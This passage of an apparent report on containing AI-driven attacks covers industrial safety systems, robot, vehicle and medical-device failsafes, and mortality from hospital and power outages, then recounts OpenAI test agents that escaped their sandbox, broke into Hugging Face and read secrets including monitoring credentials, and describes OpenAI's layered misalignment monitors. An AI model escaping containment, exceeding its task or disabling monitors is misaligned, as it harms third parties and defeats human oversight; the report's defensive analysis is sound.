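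The mistaken diagnosis in June gave the intruders two more months. Schneider Electric's specialists had examined the controller in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. In August, the control room staff again saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. After a safety trip without a visible cause, staff should therefore check the safety controller's program before they restart. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to recognise a possible cyberattack when they handle faults.

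A key switch on the controller could also have stopped the malware. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, states that Triton could be installed only while the switch was set to "PROGRAM". Plants need that setting only to change the safety logic, but Petro Rabigh had left the switch there. Once installed, the malware could bypass the switch, so turning the key back later would not have reliably stopped it.

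Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a controller version released in June 2018. It also repeated its advice to keep safety controllers in locked cabinets on isolated networks, and to show operators an alarm whenever a key is set to "PROGRAM". The FBI later also recommended regular audits of the keys. In March 2022 it warned that older versions were still in use and that an attacker could design a similar attack for other makes of safety system.

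Triton affected the safety system without upsetting the process it protected. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* that the logical next step would be to attack a plant and its safety back-up together. The intruders may already have had the access to do this, since E&E News reports that they had also got into the refinery's control systems.

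### Aurora: damage that the protection did not prevent

Idaho National Laboratory tested whether an attacker could destroy electrical machinery by misusing its controls. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) records that the laboratory ran this test, called Aurora, in March 2007 on a diesel generator rated at 3.8 megavolt-amperes.

A generator must be turning in step with the grid when a breaker connects the two. Otherwise, the grid wrenches the heavy rotor into line. The test team disconnected the generator and reconnected it out of step more than a dozen times. *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) reports twisting forces up to five times normal. Pieces flew off the coupling between the engine and the generator, and white smoke filled the room. The test damaged the generator and left the engine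 fit only for scrap, but it had no noticeable effect on the surrounding grid. According to Control Global's *Aurora is real and has caused damage*, the operator saw no effect on the screens until the coupling broke.

Engineers disagree about how well protected the generator was. Zeller, who worked for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, writes that it lacked several ordinary safeguards, including vibration switches and a limit on engine speed. He also writes that the team had disabled the synchronism check, which stops a breaker from closing when its two sides are out of step. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* states that the team had disabled no such equipment. GE's account is closer to Zeller's, since it describes a test without a synchronism check, on the assumption that an attacker had defeated it. Both sides had a stake in the dispute,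 since Zeller's employer sold protective relays and two of the magazine article's four authors came from utilities that were installing extra protection against Aurora.

Protective relays can work as designed and still fail to save a generator. Zeller explains that engineers add short delays so that brief grid disturbances do not disconnect generators unnecessarily, and that damage can occur during those delays. A synchronism check at the generator also does not detect a mismatch at a breaker farther away.

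Zeller's main remedy is to put a synchronism check on every breaker that could join the generator to the grid, including those operated by hand. A digital relay can block an out-of-step connection within three cycles of the current, or a twentieth of a second on the US grid. He also suggests a delay before any breaker closes, to give other protection time to act. In case an attacker controls the main relay, he proposes a second relay that supervises it and has no communications at all, so the attacker can't reach it through the network.

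These measures also guard against accidents. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, points out that a switching mistake can cause the same damage as an attack. A dedicated protective device costs no more than a few thousand dollars, according to Power Magazine, although a large utility might need thousands of them.

Utilities were nevertheless slow to install them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued alerts in 2007 and 2010. In the second, NERC required utilities to report their progress but said that failing to follow its recommendation would not by itself lead to enforcement. Only two utilities were installing the devices when Power Magazine's article appeared in 2013, though that number may have grown since. One utility's study had suggested that the devices might make the grid less reliable,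 and the article argues that other utilities wanted to avoid the extra audits that came with declaring more equipment critical.

### Removing the worst consequence by design

Idaho National Laboratory later developed a general method for finding and closing gaps of this kind, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). Engineers using it start with the most serious physical damage a plant could suffer and work back to the computers that could cause it. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* says the method assumes that a capable attacker is already inside and may have gone unnoticed for a long time. Operators who accept this premise cannot rely on passwords and firewalls to prevent the worst outcome.

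The method has four phases. A team first decides which events would be worst, then traces the equipment and systems each event depends on. Next it works out how an attacker could cause the event, and finally it changes the plant so that the attacker cannot, or at least so that staff find out in time. In the last phase, Idaho National Laboratory prefers "engineering solutions—not just cyber controls" (*Tier 1 Engagement Expectations*, 2021). An early description from the laboratory also includes tripwires, which reveal an attacker's approach.

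At the chemical plant, the worst event is a rupture. Suppose the contents begin to heat themselves at 165 °C and the steam supply is at 190 °C. The CCE team would ask why the plant uses steam that hot when the process needs only 140 °C, whereas a conventional security review would concentrate on who can change the set point. If the plant supplied the vessel with steam at 155 °C, through a mechanical pressure regulator with its own relief valve, the agent could leave the steam valve fully open without reaching the dangerous temperature. The agent might still ruin the batch, but the crew would no longer have to detect the attack, agree on a response and act before the vessel burst.

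Cooler steam also heats more slowly. When the contents are at 140 °C, the steam is only 15 degrees hotter than they are, instead of 50, so heat flows into the vessel at about 30% of the previous rate. Every batch therefore takes longer, whether or not anyone attacks the plant.

CCE is also "a considerable undertaking" that an organisation should repeat as time and resources allow, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023). The laboratory carries out its most intensive projects with organisations it considers highly critical to national security. Oberhaus's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (2025) presents the method as help for utilities in general, but a small water company is unlikely to have the staff for all four phases. It could still pick its worst possible event and install one independent device to guard against it.

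The argument for this approach rests mainly on physics and engineering judgement. Its benefit is hard to measure because, when a plant suffers no rupture, the approach may have prevented one or the plant may never have faced a serious attack. But the physical part of the argument does not depend on how capable the attacker is, so it will stay valid longer than an estimate of whether today's AI models can get through a particular firewall.

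### What the protection costs in daily operation

The most common drawback is the loss of remote operation. ITPro reports that after the 2026 attacks on water utilities, the FBI recommended disconnecting controllers from the public internet. An engineer who used to adjust a pumping station from home may then have to drive there, and a fault that took five minutes to correct could take an hour. A one-way gateway is a partial compromise because it lets staff read the instruments remotely but not change anything.

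Unnecessary trips also cost money. If the vessel's temperature sensor causes one false trip every ten years and each stoppage costs $60,000, as in the earlier example, the average cost is $6,000 a year. Adding a second sensor and letting either one trip the plant makes a missed emergency less likely but doubles the false trips, raising the cost to $12,000 a year. Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down when at least two readings pass the limit, so a single faulty sensor neither stops production nor prevents a necessary shutdown. This works well against random faults, but an intruder who can falsify one reading over the network can probably falsify all three.

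Most plants will have more false trips than attacks. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Staff are tempted to bypass a device that keeps stopping production, which leaves the plant without its protection during an attack.

Stopping a plant can also damage equipment. Zeller notes that an electrical breaker can burn its contacts when it opens under excessive load. Uneven cooling damages hot furnaces and turbines, and a unit that stops suddenly can disrupt the units before and after it. Restarting can be dangerous too. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while staff were starting up a unit. An attacker who cannot defeat a plant's protection might therefore do harm by repeatedly triggering it.

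Outsiders often can't tell whether an attacker or a protective device shut a plant down, as with the British gas plant that went offline for four days in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes James Griffiths, a former adviser at the intelligence agency GCHQ, who said that nothing had come out about how it happened. He added that, depending on the scale of the attack, four days could count as a fairly quick recovery. If a protective device stopped the plant before anything broke, it prevented a much longer repair.

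A plant can limit repeated safety shutdowns by requiring a technician to reset the device at the machine. An intruder can then force one stop but cannot restart the equipment to force another. The technician can also inspect the machine and compare the safety controller's program with a trusted copy before production resumes. At a site with no staff, the equipment stays off until somebody gets there, so this suits only machines that people can safely do without for that long.

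## How are people protected when the machines around them are attacked?

How to contain an attack on a machine depends on what happens to the people around it when the machine stops. An industrial plant can leave a heated vessel switched off until a technician arrives, but a patient on a ventilator can't wait that long for the machine to be restarted.

| Machine | Effect of stopping it | Usual safe state |
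|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Ends most of the danger, but can trap a person or drop a load | Stopped, with brakes holding the arm |
| Driverless car | Ends the danger from its movement, but can block a road | Stopped out of the way, with nobody underneath |
| Infusion pump | Depends on the drug | Stopped, or running at a dose that a nurse has confirmed |
| Ventilator | Can kill within minutes | Running under local control, or replaced by a hand pump |

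Other people are far from the machine but depend on a hospital's computers or on the electricity supply. They can die if either the attacker or the defenders cut off that service.

### Stopping a robot arm

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop for a robot arm. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once and leaves the brakes to halt the arm. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm before cutting their power. A category 2 stop holds the arm still with the motors powered. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because an arm with powered motors can move again on a bad command.

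Cutting the power can also hurt people. A robot arm may sag under its own weight or keep someone pinned, and a magnetic gripper drops what it is carrying. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now addresses some of these dangers. Its second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robots as installed in a workplace. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared both parts with the 2011 edition and found a new requirement that an arm hold a safe position when the power fails.

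The standard sets a safety integrity level (SIL) of 2 for the safety functions of most robots. It allows SIL 1 for small robots, with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 mm per second. These functions may act many times a day, so engineers rate them by dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand. On that scale, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. As with the chemical plant's steam valve, that figure covers chance failures, not sabotage.

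The 2011 edition did not mention cybersecurity. The new one requires a cyber threat assessment, but requires encryption and user authentication only if the assessment finds that a threat could endanger people. A manufacturer that underestimates attackers could therefore comply and leave the robot open to them. The new edition also gives local control priority over remote control and includes an interlock against unexpected restarts. Both matter when a technician is freeing a trapped colleague and someone elsewhere on the network can send a start command.

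ISO 10218 does not cover medical robots, consumer products or service robots that deal with the public. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes that robot systems are appearing in restaurants, farming and deliveries, so more people may be near robots built to other rules.

### How far away a person has to be

If a robot has no fence around it, sensors can slow and stop it as someone approaches. The system in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a laser scanner to monitor two areas around the arm. When a person enters the outer area, the arm slows in proportion to how close they are, and it stops if they enter the inner one.

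The inner area has to be large enough for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of this protective separation distance, which come to:

**distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + margins**

The margins allow for sensor errors and for a hand that reaches into the area before the scanner detects it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.15 seconds and the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It uses a single margin of 0.25 metres. An arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 seconds to brake and travels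 0.2 metres while braking. The table gives the result for this speed and two others.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 0.25 m/s | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's walk while the system reacts and brakes | 0.40 m | 0.88 m | 1.52 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.04 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
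| **Total** | **0.70 m** | **1.48 m** | **2.87 m** |

Suppose a factory has set the stopping area at 1.48 metres and an attacker doubles the arm's speed to 2 metres per second. The scanner still works and the arm still brakes, but the arm reaches the person after 0.44 seconds, still moving at about 1.3 metres per second. A separate safety controller therefore also has to check the arm's actual speed and stop it if it goes too fast. The controller should monitor the stopping distance too, because a heavier load can make the arm slower to brake. The new edition of ISO 10218 includes safety functions for both.

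Engineers can instead allow contact and limit how hard it is. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the robot may touch a person as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold for that part of the body. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, it absorbs an energy of F²/2k by the time the force reaches its limit F. The energy of the impact is ½mv², where *m* combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body). Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

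**v = F / √(m × k)**

This example uses an invented force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and effective masses of 12 kg for the robot and 4 kg for the body part. *m* is then 3 kg, and the arm may move at up to 0.55 metres per second.

ISO 10218 now gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes between impacts, where the person can recoil, and clamping, where they cannot. But a robot arm that uses little force is still dangerous if it is holding a knife. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard has dropped the term "collaborative robot" for this kind of reason, since safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. An attacker who can make the arm pick up a different tool could change the tool, the workpiece and the task without breaking any speed limit.

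### Why the stop circuit has to bypass the AI

If the emergency stop button sends its signal to the computer running the AI model that plans the arm's movements, anyone who hijacks that computer can make it ignore the button. The button should therefore be hardwired into the motors' power circuit, like a guard-door interlock. The AI can then request movements while the circuit is closed, but it cannot close the circuit itself. The scanner's stop signal needs the same separate path. The AI can safely be allowed to stop the arm too, as long as it cannot overrule a stop.

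A separate circuit is safer even when nobody has attacked the AI. If a model took a second to interpret the scanner's warning, instead of 0.15 seconds, the separation distance for an arm moving at 1 metre per second would grow from 1.48 to 3.69 metres. Few factories can spare that much room around every robot.

Conventional separation rules can slow a robot so much that there is commercial pressure to replace them. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds by Parma and colleagues, an arm under such a rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With a method that predicts the person's movement and lets the arm swerve, it completed 994 laps, though it strayed a long way from its path. The new method may be a good way to avoid accidents, but it puts the safety calculation inside the robot's motion control, so an attacker who controls the motion computer could remove the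 protection. A factory could use such software for productivity and keep the hardwired stop as a backup, with the stopping area set for the arm's highest speed.

### Driverless cars and the minimal risk condition

Engineers program a driverless car to enter a minimal risk condition when it cannot safely continue its trip. This is a stable, stopped state in which a crash is least likely. Depending on the design and the fault, the car may stop where it is or pull over to the side of the road. The choice is harder for a car than for a robot arm because the car has to move to get out of the way, and it must detect what is around it to move safely.

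On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her forward.

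Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The pedestrian had dropped out of view of the car's laser sensor, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The car then drove about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with her underneath. It had also miscalculated its position and did not detect that it was already in the kerbside lane. She was injured but survived.

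The Cruise car had already stopped when its safety program moved it 20 feet. That takes a little under two seconds at 7.7 miles per hour, or about three and a half if the car accelerates steadily from rest to that speed, so a remote supervisor had almost no chance to intervene. After hitting a person, a car should stay where it is until somebody has looked underneath. It may block traffic, but that is a much smaller risk than driving over someone its sensors no longer detect.

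No attacker was involved, but containment could trigger the same manoeuvre. If defenders cut a fleet's network link or order every car to pull over, each car has to do so using whatever its sensors can detect at that moment. Hundreds of cars stopping at once could also block ambulances, and passengers in a car that stops on a railway crossing are in more danger than if it had kept going. A safer order would tell empty cars to accept no more passengers and park, tell occupied ones to clear junctions and crossings first, and exempt any car that has just had a collision. The order is only useful if the attacker doesn't already control the cars' driving software. Otherwise, passengers need a stop control that works independently of that software.

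Outsiders may also struggle to quickly tell whether a fleet is dangerous. NHTSA records that Cruise paused its driverless operations on 26 October, 24 days after the collision. Cruise later published the findings of a law firm it had hired. The firm found no proof that staff intended to mislead regulators, but concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging without mentioning the dragging aloud.

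### Infusion pumps and ventilators

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many pumps hold a library of permitted doses for each drug. A soft limit in the library triggers a warning that a nurse can override, while a hard limit blocks the dose.

In an invented example, a nurse sets a pump to 4 millilitres an hour from a 50-millilitre syringe, and the hard limit for the drug is 12 millilitres an hour. An attacker who can change only the rate can triple the dose. If the attacker can also rewrite the library, which hospitals often update over their networks, he might run the pump at 600 millilitres an hour and empty the syringe in five minutes. The hard limit would then fail to protect the patient, just as the software limit on the set point failed to protect the vessel.

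A smaller syringe is a cruder limit, but no command can change it. If the syringe contains 8 millilitres, the worst overdose is 8 millilitres. However, the nurse would have to replace it every two hours instead of every twelve, and each change interrupts the drug and gives a tired nurse another chance to make a mistake. Hospitals could reserve small syringes for the drugs that are most dangerous in excess.

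Whether an infusion pump can be switched off safely depends on the drug it delivers. A patient receiving a painkiller on demand can usually go without it for a while, but one whose blood pressure depends on a continuous drip may collapse within minutes. For the second patient, containment means disconnecting the pump from the network and leaving it running, after a nurse has checked the drug and the rate at the bedside. If the pump no longer responds to its own buttons, the nurse needs a replacement that has never been on the network.

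A ventilator should also keep running when staff disconnect it from the network. If the ventilator fails, they can squeeze air into the patient's lungs with a hand-held bag, which needs neither electricity nor software. But each patient needs one person to squeeze the bag, so a ward with twelve ventilators and five staff could not rely on this method if all the ventilators failed together.

Manual operation also requires staff to know what the machine was doing. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an article on the field of operating heart-lung machines, describes a 2021 ransomware attack that disabled all clinical and non-clinical systems in Ireland's national health network. In such an attack, nurses lose the electronic record of a patient's dose just when they need it to set the dose by hand. A printed sheet at the bedside would solve that problem if staff keep it up to date.

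### Deaths when hospitals lose their computers

No study has measured how many people die when defenders contain an AI attack. The nearest evidence comes from studies of large power cuts and of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. None of the events studied was an AI attack.

*Hacked to Pieces*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, is the most thorough study and covers 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at patients already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because the hospital could not have chosen those patients in response to it. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers compared the two groups at the attacked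 hospitals and again at hospitals elsewhere in the state. Any extra gap at the attacked hospitals is the estimated effect of the attack.

The share of patients who died in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21%, which is roughly eight more deaths per thousand patients. The p-value is 0.07, meaning that if attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. When the researchers instead compared against hospitals that were attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, the rise was between 1.28 and 1.87 points.

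The final version, *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), appeared in an economics journal. Its abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives the increase as 34–38%, close to the higher of the two earlier estimates.

The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home, or the attacks might have brought deaths forward by a few weeks. The 30-day measure may also be too imprecise to show the effect. The evidence that attacks make hospital care more dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many people they kill who would otherwise have lived much longer.

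Hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and 26% fewer arrived by ambulance. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the remaining patients, and the researchers found no increase in deaths there. But an average over all patients can hide harm to the few who need treatment within minutes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of published cases and social media posts, cites a study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals next to one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few hospitals see only a small number of these patients in a short period.

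British evidence is less clear. The WannaCry ransomware hit the National Health Service in May 2017. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals, but no significant change in activity across the service. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links the attack to a mortality index 7.3 points higher in 2017, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 11.1. A disruption of about a week seems unlikely to raise a hospital's deaths that much over a year. The affected hospitals may already have had other problems, such as old equipment.

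Moving patients is also harder in rural areas. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther away for rural hospitals under attack than for urban ones.

These studies cannot separate the harm attackers did from the harm hospitals did by shutting down their own systems to stop the attack from spreading. Even so, the total harm suggests that disconnecting a hospital is one of the measures that need a fallback already tested on the wards.

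### Deaths after large power cuts

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for around ten hours. Officials confirmed eight deaths, seven of them in Spain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares the number of people who died that week with the number expected to die without a blackout. The expected number comes from the best of the statistical models they trained on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19.

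*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had already given a quicker estimate, based on Spain's routine monitoring of deaths.

| Study | Place and period | Excess deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinoudis and Riou | Spain, day of the blackout | 14 | −59 to 80 |
| Konstantinoudis and Riou | Spain, first three days | 167 | 28 to 300 |
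| Konstantinoudis and Riou | Spain, whole week | 72 | −202 to 319 |
| Konstantinoudis and Riou | Portugal, first three days | 6 | −65 to 73 |
| García-García and colleagues | Spain, first three days | 147 | −35 to 330 |

The two estimates of extra deaths in Spain over three days are close, which is somewhat reassuring, although the earlier one is also compatible with no extra deaths. The studies differ on who was most at risk. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the clearest rise in deaths among women aged 85 and over, while García-García and colleagues found it among people aged 65 to 84. Neither team could determine what caused the extra deaths.

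The rise in deaths in Spain is no longer clear over the whole week. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, and including days that the blackout barely affected also makes a short rise harder to detect. They found no clear effect in Portugal, perhaps because the length of the outage or the backup power at care homes differed.

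Other blackouts seem to have been deadlier than the Iberian one, which came in mild weather. Heat or cold would probably have made it worse. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 25% increase in deaths from causes other than accidents. After a power cut around Tokyo, *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found 11% more deaths over three days (95% range 2% to 22%), though deaths in the affected districts were already higher beforehand.

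A deliberate power cut could be shorter and cover a smaller area than any of these, and its planners could warn people first. But they should expect some of the deaths to come after the power is back, so a low official count on the first evening would not prove the cut was harmless.

### Whom and what to protect first

Someone standing next to a robot arm can be hurt within a second but can usually walk away, so the first step is to warn people and move them. A false alarm does little harm, since at a factory it normally interrupts work for only a few minutes. The warning has to reach people by a route the attacker does not control, such as a siren with its own wiring. It should also include advice on what to avoid. Four of the eight deaths that officials attributed to the Iberian blackout involved causes such as generator fumes or candle fires, and a message about ventilation and naked flames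 might have prevented them.

Moving a patient on a ventilator is dangerous. It is better to keep essential services running where such patients are, with batteries, oxygen cylinders, generators and water that do not depend on the network under attack or on the supply defenders are about to cut. These backups need to be installed and tested before an attack. During an attack, staff should confirm that the backups work before anyone cuts the main supply, unless waiting would put more people in danger. The excess deaths in Spain after the Iberian blackout came mainly on the two following days, so care workers should keep visiting frail people at home after power returns.

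Equipment comes last because its owner can repair or replace it. The three steps are ranked by priority, but a crew with enough people can do them all at once. In many cases the priorities don't conflict. Shutting off the steam at the chemical plant, for example, protects both the workers and the vessel.

The order matters most when saving lives means losing a machine. Suppose defenders have cut the grid supply to a district, and a hospital there is running on its own generator. The generator begins to overheat, and its protective relay is about to shut it down to save an engine worth $400,000. Twelve patients are on ventilators with 30 minutes of battery. Ambulances need 50 minutes to move them all. (All these figures are invented.)

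If the relay stops the generator now, the batteries will run out 20 minutes before the last patient has left. If staff override the relay and the engine lasts another 25 minutes before it seizes, the patients will have power for 25 + 30 = 55 minutes, which is just enough. A relay that works correctly would therefore save the engine but might cause several deaths. Under the order of protection, staff run the generator until it breaks. Designers of fire pumps have long made a similar choice, letting the pump run until it destroys itself rather than cutting off the water.

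The answer changes if the overheating engine could set fire to the ward next to it, because running it would then endanger other patients too. It also changes if there are enough nurses to ventilate everyone by hand for 20 minutes, because the hospital can then save both the patients and the engine. Staff have to find out whether either condition applies while the engine is getting hotter, and they need a gauge independent of the network to judge how long the engine will last.

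The override also creates a risk, because an attacker who could switch it on remotely could easily destroy the generator on an ordinary day. It should be a key or a lever on the generator, with no connection to any network, and the night shift has to know where it is.

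## How is a running AI system cut off from its model, accounts and network?

Stopping an attacking AI, rather than only protecting the machines and people it threatens, means cutting off something it needs. Its operator can block the model that works out each next step, the organisations that issued its logins can cancel them, and the owner of a network can disconnect the computers it is using. OpenAI took all of these measures in July 2026, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and copied some of its data.

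### How long the agents had at Hugging Face

OpenAI was giving the agents a cyber test in an environment that should have had no internet connection. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they had inferred that it might host the answers to the test.

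| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 00:54 | Agents copy data in bulk from Hugging Face's cloud systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
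| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same attack |

The alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face, and six days after the last step against Hugging Face in OpenAI's chronology. OpenAI therefore did nothing to limit the harm there. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by itself. OpenAI learned of its own part in the intrusion when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

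The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Willison's timeline, drawn from an OpenAI talk, shows them going from one compromised program to administrator control of several server clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's report describes administrator-level control of only one cluster and a foothold in another. Either way, 13 hours would have been long enough for people to respond if somebody had been watching from the start.

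In the rough estimate of the harm, detection took up nearly all the delay. But the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and its first attempt to stop the runs also mattered, because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. In that time they read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. They solved the test problem at 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs. Staff deleted the administrator account more than seven hours later.

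The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If an intruder could use those credentials to switch the sensors off, a single intrusion could both do the damage and hide it, which is a common-cause failure.

OpenAI also took a long time to find everything it had to stop. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they shut down a version they had missed from the same family. OpenAI owned the computers and had the whole company working on the problem, so an outsider trying to trace the same agents would probably have needed longer.

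Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together over an improvised message board. That period excludes the earlier warnings and the response from 19 July onwards, which matter most for judging OpenAI's containment.

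### The warnings in May and June

Around 26 May an internal OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

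The decision on 27 June is understandable, because agents in a cyber test are supposed to probe computers and the staff could plausibly attribute the alert to the test. But they had not established that the activity was harmless, and by then agents had already taken over a service that many research jobs shared.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded that service, and it failed. The next day, responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service without the known weaknesses, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight that night.

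This first containment failed because OpenAI removed the route and then restarted the same kind of agent on the same kind of task. Gruetzemacher advises neutralising an AI system before lifting restrictions, which applies here. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the agents' communication was. The research agents had also trained while the first message board was in use, and they soon found a way to set up another.

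### What OpenAI's later monitoring might have caught

OpenAI did not have its monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intended) running on these tests. It has since extended them, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new system. Diario TI's Spanish-language account, *OpenAI*, explains its four layers. Detectors that need little computing power first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can go through the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a final automated step compares that history with network records to decide whether to alert a person. The first layer also passes on a random 5% of the activity it has not flagged, in case it misses unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

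OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

Thirty hours before 04:38 on 11 July is 22:38 on 9 July, which roughly matches OpenAI's account of an agent that broke out late that night. But agents had first reached the internet almost two days earlier. OpenAI may not count that first contact as an escape, or the monitors may not have reacted to it. Replaying a known incident is also an easy test, because engineers built the system after studying what it had to catch.

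An incident in September is better evidence because it was a new event in real conditions. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for its most advanced models. This is only one case, and the figures are again OpenAI's.

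### The 30-minute rule

On 27 June, staff saw the alert and let the test continue, so faster alerts would not have helped. OpenAI has therefore also changed what responders should do when they are unsure. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

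The rule changes what happens by default. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the rule, it would stop unless somebody had shown that it was safe. Applied to the alert on 19 July, it would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. (That alert came from an ordinary security tool, so whether the rule would cover a similar one depends on how OpenAI classifies it.)

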